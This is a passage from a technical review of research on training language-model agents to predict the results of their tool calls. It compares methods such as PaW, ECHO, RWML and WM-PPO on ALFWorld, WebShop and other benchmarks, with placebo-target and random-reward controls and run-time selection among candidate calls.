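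| Benchmark and model size | GRPO | GRPO with PaW | GiGPO | GiGPO with PaW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 70.0 ± 4.2 | 77.9 ± 2.7 | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 90.4 ± 1.3 |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 77.6 ± 5.2 | 80.6 ± 3.1 | 90.8 ± 1.3 | 91.8 ± 1.2 |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 60.6 ± 4.6 | 68.6 ± 2.9 | 66.2 ± 3.4 | 75.3 ± 3.2 |
| WebShop, 7B | 66.5 ± 3.6 | 70.5 ± 2.9 | 73.8 ± 3.2 | 76.7 ± 2.7 |
| Search, 3B | 43.9 | 44.8 | 41.2 | 44.2 |
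| Search, 7B | 47.9 | 48.8 | 45.8 | 47.5 |

PaW does better in every row. At 1.5B, the four gains are between 2.3 and 3.4 times their standard errors, which is good evidence for an effect. At 7B on ALFWorld and WebShop, no gain exceeds 1.5 standard errors.

The 7B baselines on ALFWorld need extra caution. *EnvRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports exactly the same averages and standard deviations as another group for GRPO and GiGPO on all six types of household task. Independent training runs would not agree to the decimal, so at least one group, and probably both, took these numbers from elsewhere instead of training the baselines alongside its own method.

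PaW's benefit shrinks as models grow. With GRPO on WebShop, it added 8.0 points at 1.5B parameters, 4.0 at 7B and 2.4 at 14B. Larger models have less room to improve, but this is only part of the reason, because the share of failures that PaW removed also fell, from about 20% at 1.5B to about 12% at 7B and 9% at 14B.

The effect was by far the largest for Llama-3.2-3B, which reached 4.0% on WebShop with GRPO and 62.2% with PaW. With GRPO alone, the agent almost never earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. With PaW, it trained on the shop's responses from the start and eventually began to complete purchases. GRPO could then learn from those successes.

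The theoretical case for prediction is strongest in this situation, and the size of the gain leaves little doubt that PaW rescued the run. It's less clear why PaW worked, since any update that made the agent try different things might have led to a first success. Lu and colleagues did compare PaW with versions that use mismatched or random responses, but only on a Qwen model that could already learn from rewards.

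They also tested whether the benefit extends beyond the training environments. In ALFWorld rooms not seen during training, the 1.5B model succeeded on 66.7% of tasks when trained with GRPO and 76.3% when trained with PaW. This 9.6-point gain is at least as large as the one in familiar rooms, so PaW did not just help the agent memorise the layout.

In a harder test, the same household agents attempted WebShop tasks without any training there. Success was 5.7% with GRPO and 10.8% with PaW. The average score, which gives credit for partly suitable products, was 13.2 with GRPO and 44.8 with PaW, compared with 23.1 for the untrained model. Training on household tasks thus made the agent worse at shopping with GRPO alone, but better with PaW. Knowing about kitchens does not help to predict shopping pages, so PaW may have preserved or improved some general skill, such as reading an observation carefully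 before acting.

Lu and colleagues also tested prediction directly, on 256 unseen ALFWorld cases. The model had to pick the actual response to an action from eight options, and the other seven were real results of other actions in the same situation. The starting model chose correctly 28% of the time, the GRPO model 22% and the PaW model 42%. This test is more informative than average cross-entropy because the model can't do well on it just by knowing the format of a response. GRPO's decline resembles the effect of ordinary SFT on terminal prediction in the ActObs experiments.

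### Why cross-entropy helped ECHO and not PaW

When Lu and colleagues replaced PaW's clipped absolute error with cross-entropy, the 1.5B model scored 68.5% on ALFWorld and 57.2% on WebShop, compared with 70.0% and 60.6% without a prediction loss. These differences are smaller than the standard deviation between runs, so it isn't certain that cross-entropy lowered performance. But it clearly eliminated PaW's entire benefit, whereas ECHO used cross-entropy and improved.

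Lu and colleagues blame unpredictable text such as product identifiers. This must be part of the answer, because terminal output is far more predictable.

The losses also differ in strength, and the ablation does not separate the effect of strength from that of shape. ECHO's weight is 0.05, while PaW's is still about 0.3 when the agent succeeds 70% of the time. PaW's own loss works at this weight because its gradients are so small. Switching to cross-entropy without lowering the weight made the prediction loss much stronger, and a weight of 0.1 was already too high for ECHO.

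*EnvRL* uses the same 1.5B model, benchmarks and learning rate as PaW, which makes their results useful to compare. Wang and colleagues apply a plain cross-entropy loss whose weight falls from 0.2 to zero over training. With this loss alone, success rose from 72.8% to 73.5% on ALFWorld and from 56.8% to 64.5% on WebShop. The ALFWorld gain is negligible, but the gain on WebShop, which has the noisiest observations, is nearly as large as PaW's. Cross-entropy can therefore help on shopping pages if its weight is modest.

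Model size may also matter. Ran and colleagues applied ECHO's loss, with a weight of 0.02, to search questions, where the response is retrieved Wikipedia text. They tried eight combinations of model and reinforcement learning method and averaged the results separately for questions that need one fact and those that need several.

| Model size | Comparisons in which ECHO's loss helped | Comparisons in which it hurt |
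|---|---|---|
| 1.5B to 1.7B | 3 | 7 |
| 3B to 8B | 6 | 0 |

This would be expected if acting and predicting compete for capacity in small networks. The evidence is only moderate, since Ran and colleagues report no repeated runs and five of the eight combinations use small models. One of their main examples of harm is also fragile. With Qwen3-1.7B, ECHO's loss lowered the average on harder questions from 18.88% to 17.71%, but about 1.0 of those 1.17 points comes from five questions in Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions but counts as much in the average as a dataset with over 12,000. The loss raised the same model's score on WebShop from 37.8% to 40.4%.

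Loss weight is probably the main reason for the contrast between ECHO and PaW, and a heavy weight is probably more harmful with noise and in small models. The missing experiment would run PaW's agents with cross-entropy at several weights between 0.01 and 0.2. If the benefit returned, most of PaW's special loss would be unnecessary.

### When prediction damages the agent

No single weight is safe in every setup. ECHO's runs could collapse at a weight of 0.2, but Wang and colleagues kept it at 0.2 throughout training in one experiment and still beat GRPO, scoring 74.2% on ALFWorld and 62.8% on WebShop. Their usual schedule, which lowers the weight, scored 77.4% and 67.0%. ECHO's runs lasted at least 500 steps and Wang's only 150, so the damage may have had less time to build up in Wang's runs.

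PaW's loss is gentler, but it can also break an agent. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran PaW on a 4-billion-parameter model as a baseline for its own method. It replaced GRPO with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains a second model, the critic, to estimate the expected reward from each state. On ALFWorld, a single run of PaW at its published settings reached 85.4%, while three runs of PPO alone averaged 63.5% and none passed 71%.

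On ScienceWorld, training collapsed with the same settings. Between the 16th and 20th rounds, the share of the agent's responses without the tag that marks an action rose from 0.8% to 78%. The environment could not extract an action from those responses, and final success was 6.0%. The usual warning sign, a sudden jump in how far each update moves the policy, did not appear. Halving the weight prevented the collapse and gave 35.6% success, and a quarter of the weight gave 32.4%, both below the 39.3% from PPO alone.

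This failure exposes a risk in PaW's schedule. The weight is highest when the agent rarely succeeds, which is also when the reward is least able to correct any damage. The schedule rescued Llama on WebShop, but ScienceWorld's long room descriptions may have made the same high weight harmful. Developers who use the schedule would benefit from tracking the share of valid calls during training, because neither a falling prediction loss nor stable updates would have revealed the failure.

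### Predicting less of the response

If unpredictable text is the problem, a trainer can remove it from the targets. The DGS-WM method does this with Ran and colleagues' filter, described earlier. The table compares DGS-WM with plain GRPO and with ECHO's loss.

| Model and task | GRPO (%) | With ECHO's loss (%) | With DGS-WM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, questions needing one fact | 44.64 | 44.32 | 45.77 |
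| 1.7B, questions needing several facts | 18.88 | 17.71 | 22.06 |
| 1.7B, WebShop | 37.8 | 40.4 | 43.2 |
| 8B, questions needing one fact | 45.93 | 48.75 | 50.14 |
| 8B, questions needing several facts | 35.79 | 38.15 | 40.48 |
| 8B, WebShop | 43.8 | 45.0 | 47.2 |

DGS-WM also came first in all six other combinations of model and reinforcement learning method, though some of the gains were under one point.

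It's harder to tell whether the gain came from selecting relevant text. When Ran and colleagues kept the whole response and only reduced the weight on well-predicted targets, the 1.7B model scored 20.31% on the harder questions, compared with 17.71% with ECHO's loss, but this change also weakens the prediction loss overall. When they selected relevant text without reducing those weights, the model scored 21.66%. Selection therefore seems to matter more, but they took ECHO's weight from the original paper and did not tune it for search, so tuning ECHO might have closed some of the gap.

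### Inferring the call from its effect

Wang and colleagues add a second task, in which the model sees two consecutive observations and infers the call that led from one to the other. If the savings balance was €2,000 and is now €1,100, the model should infer a payment of €900. The model doesn't predict observations in this task, so it never has to predict the confirmation number, though the number can appear in the input.

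The following results are for the 1.5B model with GRPO.

| Extra training task | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| Predict the next observation | 73.5 | 64.5 |
| Infer the call | 71.9 | 66.0 |
| Both | 77.4 | 67.0 |

On WebShop, inferring the call worked at least as well as predicting the response, and combining the two tasks added little. On ALFWorld, neither task helped much alone, but together they added 4.6 points. Wang and colleagues explain that ALFWorld's observations often reveal the action, which makes inferring it too easy to be useful alone. That doesn't explain why the two tasks worked so much better together. The baseline and the full method each varied by nearly four points between runs, so the extra gain from combining the tasks may be partly chance.

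Both tasks leave out the earlier history, as *TAPO* does, so they have the same weakness after a timed-out payment. This matters less in ALFWorld and WebShop, where much of the situation is clear from a page or room description.

With 7B models, the full method's gains over GRPO fell to 2.8 points on ALFWorld and 2.5 on WebShop, a decline roughly similar to PaW's.

### Valuing predicted responses

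All of these methods treat a prediction as good if it matches the true response. Gao and colleagues also consider how the response affects the agent's chance of success. Their method, WM-PPO, keeps the world model separate from the policy. At each step of its main training attempts, the policy proposes four calls and executes the first. The world model predicts the response to each distinct proposal, and PPO's critic estimates the agent's chance of success after that response. Training then makes the most promising call more likely, even if the agent never executed it.

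In the rent example, the policy might propose a payment from each account and execute the one from checking. If the world model has learned enough about the balances, it predicts a refusal for checking and a confirmation for savings, and the critic scores the savings payment higher. The policy can then learn to pay from savings without having done so in that attempt.

Such estimates are often wrong, so Gao and colleagues check them against real outcomes. They return to a random step of an attempt, try a different call and run the task to the end. They give a comparison more weight in training if similar comparisons have agreed with these outcomes. The check requires an environment that can restore an earlier state, which rules out most live services.

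On ALFWorld, with about the same number of real steps, success rose from 63.5% with PPO to 87.5%. On ScienceWorld, it rose from 39.3% to 52.9%, with 13% more real steps. The controls add the parts of the method one at a time. Each row gives the mean and standard deviation of three runs.

| Training | ALFWorld (%) | ScienceWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 63.5 ± 9.8 | 39.3 ± 1.5 |
| With attempts that branch from earlier steps | 78.5 ± 9.4 | 40.8 ± 3.9 |
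| Also with values for proposed calls, without predicting responses | 84.4 ± 9.0 | 46.1 ± 5.2 |
| Same, but with values based on predicted responses | 88.4 ± 2.3 | 47.2 ± 2.8 |
| Also with predicted responses used to train the critic | 87.5 ± 0.9 | 52.9 ± 2.3 |

More than half of the improvement on ALFWorld appears before the method predicts anything. Scoring the proposed calls directly, without a world model, comes within 4.0 points of scoring their predicted responses on ALFWorld and within 1.1 on ScienceWorld. Both gaps are well within the variation between runs. Prediction contributes most clearly in the last step on ScienceWorld, where using predicted responses to train the critic added 5.7 points, or about 2.7 standard errors. No control trains the critic on direct scores in the same way, so even this gain might be possible without predicted text.

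WM-PPO also loses the main practical advantage of ECHO and PaW, which add almost no compute. It needed 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours per round of training as PPO with a comparable number of real steps. The extra compute could be worthwhile when real tool calls are slow or expensive. The deployed agent still runs without the world model or the critic.

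## Tests with wrong targets and random rewards

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing an agent trained to predict responses with one that wasn't. This can show that the extra training helped, but not that it helped by improving prediction. The first agent also received more updates and more practice with the environment's wording, either of which could raise its score even if it learned nothing about what its calls do. Measuring prediction accuracy before and after training doesn't show whether better prediction caused the gain, because the same training could improve prediction and action separately.

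Medical researchers handle this problem with a placebo, which resembles the real treatment but lacks the active ingredient. In prediction training, a placebo target can be a real response to a different call. In the rent example, the model would read the payment of €900 from the checking account and learn to predict `Paid. Confirmation 5518. Balance: 312.40`, which the bank sent after another customer's payment. The format and amount of training stay the same, but the target is no longer the result of the call. If the agent still improves just as much, knowledge of what its calls do cannot explain the improvement.

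Training on wrong targets can make an agent worse, so it isn't a neutral control. For example, an agent that learns that overdrafts go through may pay from an account with too little money. If an agent trained on true targets does better than one trained on wrong targets, either the true targets helped or the wrong ones hurt, so the experiment also needs an agent with no prediction training. Wrong targets also teach some true things, such as how the bank words its replies and how often payments fail. The gap between true and wrong targets therefore measures only the value of matching each call to its own result.

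### Rewarding predictions for their meaning

The most extensive placebo experiment is on RWML, which works differently from ECHO and PaW. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) treat prediction as a separate reinforcement learning task. The model reads the history and a call, reasons in writing, then writes the response it expects. A separate embedding model converts the prediction and the true response into vectors, which are close together when the texts have similar meanings. The model is trained using GRPO, with a reward of 1 if the vectors are close enough and 0 otherwise.

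A prediction such as "the bank will refuse because the balance is too low" could get the full reward for `Error: insufficient funds`, although cross-entropy would penalise its wording. But an embedding can miss small differences that matter. For structured tool responses, Yu and colleagues got better results by measuring word overlap, probably because the embedding was less sensitive to missing fields and values.

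RWML needs no demonstrations or task reward. It trains on the model's own attempts, three per task on ALFWorld. To find calls worth learning from, the researchers train a helper model on 10% of the data and use it to predict the responses in the rest. They discard 90% of the calls whose responses the helper predicts reliably.

The tests used Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld and Qwen3-8B on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which agents help retail, telecom and airline customers. The table gives average success rates.

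| Training | ALFWorld (%) | τ²-bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| SFT on the literal responses | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| RWML | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| GRPO with task reward | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| SFT on the literal responses, then GRPO | 80.4 | 40.3 |
| RWML, then GRPO | 87.9 | 43.7 |

On τ²-bench, RWML alone did as well as GRPO with a task reward. On ALFWorld it did much worse, but the RWML-trained model was still a better starting point for GRPO than the untrained model. The gains of 6.9 and 5.7 points over GRPO alone are much larger than the reported spread across three runs. But the untrained models have a similar spread, so the three runs are probably repeated tests of one trained model, in which case the spread would not include variation between training runs.

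SFT on the same data made both agents worse, much as training only on observations did in the ActObs experiments. Training on ALFWorld data also lowered the model's score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, by 10.1 points with SFT and 2.4 points with RWML.

RWML also reduced the share of tool calls with invented names or wrong arguments on τ²-bench from 24.9% to 8.8%. Learning which calls fail would produce this improvement, but so might just becoming more careful about format.

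To separate these explanations, Yu and colleagues trained a control on the same data with a reward for correct format alone. It scored 15.1% on ALFWorld and 32.2% on τ²-bench, barely above the untrained models, and they conclude that the gains come from learning a world model. The control makes formatting practice an unlikely explanation, but it is weak evidence against the possibility that reinforcement learning in general would produce the gains. Once every prediction in a group has the right format, all the rewards are equal, GRPO's scores are zero and the model stops changing. The control therefore probably changed much less than the RWML model did.

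### The audit

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, repeated RWML with stronger controls. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 ALFWorld calls, changing only the reward. One copy was rewarded for matching the true response, and another for matching a real ALFWorld response from a different call. A third was rewarded by simulated coin flip, regardless of what it wrote. None was rewarded for completing tasks.

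The researchers then had each model attempt every test task 64 times with a list of the currently permitted actions in the prompt and 64 times without it. A second language model judged whether predictions for 1,200 new calls correctly described the action's effect. All figures are percentages.

| Reward | Prediction accuracy | pass@1, with list | pass@64, with list | pass@1, no list | pass@64, no list |
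|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.75 | 11.48 | 56.20 | 0.02 | 1.09 |
| True response | 57.00 | 37.30 | 83.94 | 8.95 | 52.92 |
| Mismatched response | 27.25 | 34.55 | 83.21 | 14.52 | 70.80 |
| Coin flip | 52.75 | 30.41 | 87.23 | 14.34 | 74.09 |

With the list, the model trained on mismatched responses predicted much worse than the untrained model but succeeded three times as often. Training on true targets raised pass@1 by 25.82 points over the untrained model, and training on mismatched targets raised it by 23.07. The remaining 2.75 points, or 11% of the gain from true targets, depended on pairing each call with its own response. Training with rewards set by coin flips alone produced 73% of that gain.

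Without the list, the model trained on true responses did worst of the three. Its pass@1 was 5.6 points below that of the model trained on mismatched responses, and it solved 145 of the 274 tasks at least once, while the mismatched-response model solved 194. Its more accurate predictions did not make it better at writing actions.

Much of the improvement in every trained model came from producing actions the environment could execute. With the list, the untrained model failed to carry out an action in 63% of its steps, because it wrote something the environment could not parse or chose an action that was impossible at that point. All three trained models failed in less than 20%. They also spent 2% to 3% of their steps stuck repeating a cycle of observations and actions, compared with 25% for the untrained model.

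An agent can learn both habits without knowing what its actions do. In one attempt, the model trained on mismatched responses was holding an apple in front of an open microwave. It wrote that heating the apple there would not work, considered the stove, and then tried the microwave "just in case". The microwave heated the apple, and the model completed the task.

Che and colleagues also compared the models at 710 fixed decision points. The model trained on true responses favoured the real next observation over a mismatched one more strongly than the model trained on mismatched responses did, by an average factor of nearly 10,000. Yet after reasoning, the trained models chose similar actions, which differed from the untrained model's. This is direct evidence that a network may store knowledge of consequences without using it to choose calls.

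### How precise is the 11%?

With 64 attempts at each of 274 tasks, chance variation between attempts has little effect on the results. The results may still vary noticeably between training runs, and Che and colleagues report no repeated runs.

The paper's appendix offers a rough way to estimate how much results vary between runs. In two further runs, the researchers scored predictions against true responses in one and mismatched responses in the other, then shuffled the scores within each group, so a good prediction could receive a bad one's score. Like the coin-flip rewards in the earlier run, these shuffled scores carry no information about which prediction was better, so the three runs should give fairly similar results. With the list, pass@1 was 28.43% with shuffled true scores, 30.41% with coin flips and 31.72% with shuffled mismatched scores.

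That range of 3.3 points is wider than the 2.75-point gap between true and mismatched targets, so another pair of runs might well double the 11% or reduce it to zero. For pass@64, the range among the three runs is almost 16 points. Some of this variation may be systematic, since coin-flip rewards nearly always differ within a group, while real scores are often all equal and then produce no update. Still, the variation is a reason not to read much into small differences in this study.

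The evidence that an informative reward helps is somewhat better. The model trained on true responses scored 7.1 points above the average of the three runs with uninformative rewards. That difference is 28% of its gain over no training, so most of the gain did not depend on the reward containing information about the environment.

### Why would a coin flip help?

A random reward should not teach a model anything in particular. The score of each prediction is independent of what the model wrote and averages zero, so the expected update from the reward is

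E[score × ∇ log *p*(prediction)] = E[score] × E[∇ log *p*(prediction)] = 0

Individual updates are rarely zero, however. With eight predictions per group, the chance that all the coin flips agree is under 1%, so almost every group updates the model in a random direction. The format-only reward of Yu and colleagues would have stopped producing updates early on. This difference may explain why coin flips changed the agent so much more, but it does not explain why random updates would improve the agent.

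GRPO's clipping can give random updates a consistent direction, but mainly when the trainer makes several updates from the same batch. Che and colleagues made one update per batch, so clipping should rarely have mattered. Their training loss also included a small entropy bonus, which steadily encourages more varied text. With no informative reward to counteract it, the bonus may have had an unusually large effect. The coin-flip model wrote 150 tokens per step, compared with 113 for the untrained model, and considered more than one candidate action in 12.7% of the sampled steps, up from 7.7%. Training with coin flips but without the entropy bonus would test this.

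The effect also appears outside agent training. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026), cited by Che and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning can raise reasoning scores even when the reward has little or nothing to do with the right answer. Whatever the cause, a large gain over an untrained model is poor evidence that a particular reward taught the model what its designers intended.

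### Other environments and another training method

The audit's results on ScienceWorld support the same conclusion, but less strongly, because every model nearly always failed. The agents had no list of actions in ScienceWorld.

| Reward | Prediction accuracy (%) | pass@1 (%) | Tasks solved at least once, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.67 | 0.73 | 19 |
| True response | 71.67 | 1.65 | 23 |
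| Mismatched response | 10.08 | 1.14 | 29 |
| Coin flip | 33.92 | 1.25 | 32 |

On ScienceWorld, training on true targets nearly doubled prediction accuracy, a much larger improvement than on ALFWorld, but raised pass@1 by less than one point. By the same calculation as before, 55% of that gain depended on pairing calls with their correct responses. Nearly all of the lead over mismatched targets came from biology tasks, where the model trained on true responses succeeded in 14.9% of attempts, compared with 4.9% for the model trained on mismatched responses. The ScienceWorld figures are therefore too fragile to show whether correct pairing accounts for a large or small share of the gain.

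Che and colleagues also tested self-distillation, in which a model learns from a fixed copy of itself, called the teacher. The teacher is given the next observation in advance. The student gets only the history and the action, and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token of its prediction. On ALFWorld with the list, pass@1 was 29.29% when the teacher was given the true observation and 26.69% when it was given a mismatched one, so about 15% of the gain over no training depended on correct pairing. Without the list, the two versions were practically equal, at 4.77% and 4.90%. Correct content therefore had a weak effect under self-distillation as well as under GRPO.

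The last environment, VisualWebArena, requires an agent to use websites from screenshots. Rewarding correct predictions would require another model to describe each screenshot in words, so Che and colleagues set the reward by coin flip and compared the result only with the untrained model. Pass@1 rose from 11.48% to 12.66% and pass@64 from 34.83% to 39.80%, which is ten more tasks out of 201. Their 95% interval for the pass@64 gain runs from 1 to 19 tasks. They present this as a simpler training design, but without a model trained on true responses, the experiment does not show how much performance is lost by simplifying.

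The paper uses a percent sign for both percentage points and relative changes, so its headline figures are easy to misread. The "15.3–61.6%" drop in prediction accuracy with mismatched targets and the 2.75% gap in pass@1 are in percentage points. The 14.3% improvement in pass@64 on VisualWebArena is relative, equal to 5.0 percentage points.

### The opposite result from PaW

PaW adds prediction to GRPO with a task reward. Lu and colleagues tested it with two kinds of placebo targets, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model from their main experiments. In one control, they shuffled which observations were paired with which actions. In the other, they replaced the observations with random tokens.

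| Training | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 70.0 | 60.6 |
| With true pairs | 77.9 | 68.6 |
| With shuffled pairs | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| With random tokens | 69.8 | 60.8 |

On ALFWorld, training on true pairs added 7.9 points, while training on shuffled pairs added 2.2. The remaining 5.7 points, or 72% of the gain, depended on correct pairing. On WebShop, 92.5% of the gain did. Lu and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from learning valid transitions. This conclusion seems to contradict the audit.

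These shares are also imprecise. The results are averages of three training runs, but the paper gives no standard deviations for the controls. If the controls varied about as much as GRPO alone did, the gaps between true and shuffled pairs are 2.0 standard errors on ALFWorld and 2.4 on WebShop. That is fair evidence that correct pairing matters, but the true shares could be much larger or smaller.

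PaW's loss also makes its placebos weaker than they look. It gives almost no weight to very unlikely tokens, so training on random ones is nearly the same as not training on prediction at all, and this control matched GRPO, as expected. To a lesser degree, the loss also discounts words in a shuffled response that make no sense after the action. The true targets probably changed the model more than the placebos did, so the 72% may be too high.

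Even so, most of the apparent conflict disappears once the baselines are comparable. Correct pairing added 2.75 points in the audit and 5.7 in PaW, which are not very far apart given the uncertainty in both. The shares differ so much mainly because they are fractions of different gains, 25.8 points in the audit and 7.9 in PaW.

The audit uses no task reward and starts from an untrained model that fails to execute most of its actions. Almost any training that fixes this produces a large gain, including training on the placebos. PaW's baseline has already learned from the task reward to write valid actions and finish tasks, so a placebo has much less to improve. Lu and colleagues list a success rate of 4.1% for their untrained model on ALFWorld. PaW's total gain over that model is 73.8 points, and correct pairing accounts for only 8% of it, a slightly smaller share than in the audit.

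The two studies therefore answer different questions. The audit shows that a model's improvement over its untrained version is weak evidence that it benefited from accurate predictions. PaW's controls suggest that accurate predictions can further improve an agent that already learns from task rewards. PaW's question is usually the relevant one for a developer who has a task reward.

Yu and colleagues propose RWML mainly as preparation for GRPO with a task reward. The audit does not test this claim, which is the method's most useful one. The 6.9-point gain on ALFWorld after the GRPO stage could come from accurate predictions or from a general improvement that training on mismatched targets would also produce. Giving the audit's four models the same GRPO training on task rewards, with several runs of each, would help distinguish these explanations.

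### Wrong responses in supervised training

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues ran similar controls for ActObs, which trains on the terminal output in logged transcripts. One control paired each command with output from another transcript, and the other used unrelated production logs of matching length and format. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after SFT.

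| Training targets | pass@1 (%) | pass@4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 9.2 ± 0.5 | 18.2 ± 0.8 |
| Actions and true output | 7.9 ± 0.5 | 16.1 ± 0.8 |
| Actions and shuffled output | 3.7 ± 0.7 | 9.0 ± 1.2 |
| Actions and unrelated logs | 7.9 ± 0.9 | 16.9 ± 1.5 |

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues take the 4.2-point gap between true and shuffled output, which is almost five standard errors, as evidence that correct pairing matters. But true output brought no gain over training on actions alone, so there is no gain to attribute, even in part, to correct pairing. The experiment shows that plausible false output harms an agent, but not that true output helps it.

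The model trained on unrelated logs did as well as the one trained on true output, even though the logs contain no information about what the commands do. Presumably a model learns that such logs are unrelated to the command and treats them separately. Shuffled terminal output looks like a real result, so the model learns false associations from it. If the shuffled output also replaced the true output as context, the model had to imitate expert commands that made no sense given the output before them, which would do further damage.

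ActObs showed its benefits only after GRPO, but the published results for both controls cover only the SFT stage. Its strongest result, the gain on code editing with the 4-billion-parameter model, therefore has no published comparison with either control.

### Knowing the state of a Rubik's cube

The environments in these tests may reward the wrong kind of prediction. A response from ALFWorld or a terminal contains some facts that matter for the next decision and many that do not. A Rubik's cube has far less irrelevant detail. Its state is a definite arrangement of coloured stickers, every move changes that state in a fixed way, and a player who loses track of the state cannot solve the cube.

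Gupta, Conklin and colleagues (2025) used this puzzle in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*. According to Che and colleagues' summary, they trained models to predict the true state of the cube and tested them with a probe, a small classifier that estimates the state from a network's internal activity. Training on prediction raised the probe's accuracy, and models with higher probe accuracy gained more from later GRPO training.

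This is more direct evidence that accurate prediction matters than average success rates are, because it links a model's internal representations to how much it later learns from rewards. It is still a correlation, since a model that trained well for some other reason might both represent the cube better and benefit more from GRPO. The result also may not apply to tools whose responses reveal only part of the state, such as a bank whose reply never arrives.

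In the cube study, as with ActObs and the main use of RWML, the benefit appears during later training on task rewards. If knowing the consequences of its actions mostly helps a model learn from rewards, a test that ends before this training would miss much of the benefit.

### Targets the agent asks for

Another way to get more relevant targets is to have the agent write out what information it needs. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called agent-authored world modelling (AAWM). At each step of a logged attempt, the agent writes three claims about the environment and three questions whose answers could affect its next action. A search program finds relevant calls and responses in other attempts. A larger model uses these to write a short text that corrects the claims and answers the questions, and the agent learns to produce that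 text from the current situation.

Before paying the rent, for instance, an agent might ask what the bank does when an account holds too little money. The search would find earlier refusals, and the target might be that the bank rejects the whole payment and moves no money. That is more useful to the next customer's agent than `Balance: 640.00`. It is also a looser kind of outcome prediction, because the agent learns how the tool generally behaves instead of what a particular call will return.

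Cai and colleagues compared AAWM with implicit world modelling, the next-observation method from the Early Experience study. Both methods started from the same logged attempts, with three alternative actions tried at each step. All models then imitated 32 expert attempts and trained with GRPO. The table gives success rates in percent, with standard deviations over three runs.

| Benchmark and model size | No prediction stage | Next observation | Agent-authored targets |
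|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 74.0 ± 4.6 | 76.8 ± 2.8 | 83.1 ± 1.7 |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 84.6 ± 1.3 | 86.7 ± 2.0 | 90.1 ± 2.0 |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 59.4 ± 2.7 | 67.2 ± 4.1 | 73.4 ± 3.6 |
| WebShop, 7B | 70.6 ± 4.8 | 73.2 ± 2.5 | 76.6 ± 2.1 |

Agent-authored targets scored highest in every case. Their lead over next-observation targets was 3.3 standard errors for the small model on ALFWorld and about two in the other cases. The gap was larger before GRPO. On ALFWorld, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 12.0% with imitation alone, 3.1% after training on next observations and 24.7% after training on agent-authored targets. Early Experience found that next-observation training helped on ALFWorld, but its models imitated many more demonstrations afterwards, which may have corrected any harm to their choice of actions.

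Training on targets written by a 30-billion-parameter model may have given the agent some of that model's knowledge, but Cai and colleagues report that the advantage remained when the 7-billion-parameter agent wrote its own targets. They also tested other texts written by the large model. The following results are for the small agent before GRPO.

| Extra training text | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) |
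|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Description of what the action changed (one run) | 9.4 | 5.7 |
| Lesson written in hindsight from the same evidence | 20.8 | 6.2 |
| Agent-authored targets without evidence from other attempts | 19.3 | 7.5 |
| Agent-authored targets without the agent's questions and beliefs | 18.0 | 7.0 |
| Full agent-authored targets | 24.7 | 10.7 |

Describing only the change, which some researchers suggest as a remedy for noisy observations, barely helped this agent. A hindsight lesson produced about two thirds of the full gain on ALFWorld and a third on WebShop. Much of AAWM's benefit on household tasks therefore seems to come from useful explanations, whether or not the agent asked for them. This is consistent with the success of written reflections in Early Experience.

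Agent-authored targets are sometimes inaccurate. Three language models judged that the evidence supported the claims in 80% of sampled targets, and human reviewers judged the same for 70% of a smaller sample. Next observations are correct by definition but made worse targets, which fits the earlier argument about objective mismatch. Accuracy may still matter, because most of the agent-authored targets passed the check. Training on targets written for unrelated situations would show how much of the benefit depends on the targets' content, just as training on shuffled responses does for ordinary prediction.

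## Using predicted outcomes at run time

An agent can use its predictions directly, by forecasting the result of a tool call before deciding whether to make it. Accuracy is essential for this use, because a wrong forecast can lead the agent to make a bad payment or block a good one. Researchers disagree about whether training on accurate predictions also makes an agent act better.

Predictions are most valuable for irreversible tool calls. For example, an agent that can predict how a bank would respond to several possible payments can compare them without making any.

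### Choosing among candidate calls

Guo and colleagues call their version of this "self-verification sampling". The model writes *k* candidate calls for the same request *x*. For each candidate *y*, it computes π(pass | *x*, *y*), the probability that the result will begin with the marker for a pass. The software executes only the candidate with the highest probability. *Qwen-AgentWorld* puts predictions inside the agent's ordinary reasoning, but DyMo keeps the prediction separate, so software can read it as a number. Checking a candidate takes much less computation than writing it, because the model doesn't have to write out the predicted response.

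Guo and colleagues tested this on their best model, which had learned to predict results in both supervised training and reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the 683 held-out prompts. In greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely next token, so it produces a single call with no randomness.

| Method | All prompts | Prompts that need a specific call | Prompts that no tool fits |
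|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 86.68 | 85.56 | 90.29 |
| 1 random candidate | 84.26 | 83.46 | 85.65 |
| Best of 2 candidates | 86.71 | 86.44 | 86.86 |
| Best of 4 | 87.67 | 87.61 | 87.41 |
| Best of 16 | 88.29 | 88.03 | 88.38 |
| Best of 64 | 88.43 | 87.75 | 89.32 |

Going from one candidate to 64 raises the score by 4.2 points, but more than half of that gain only makes up for the loss from random sampling. With 64 candidates, the score is 1.75 points, or about 12 prompts, higher than with greedy decoding, which needs one call and no forecast. Greedy decoding is still slightly better on prompts that no tool fits. Four candidates give most of the benefit, so there is little reason to use 64.

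Guo and colleagues found at least one correct call among the candidates for over 93% of prompts, so a perfect forecaster could select a correct call that often. Selecting calls with DyMo's forecasts achieves roughly half of the possible improvement over picking a candidate at random.

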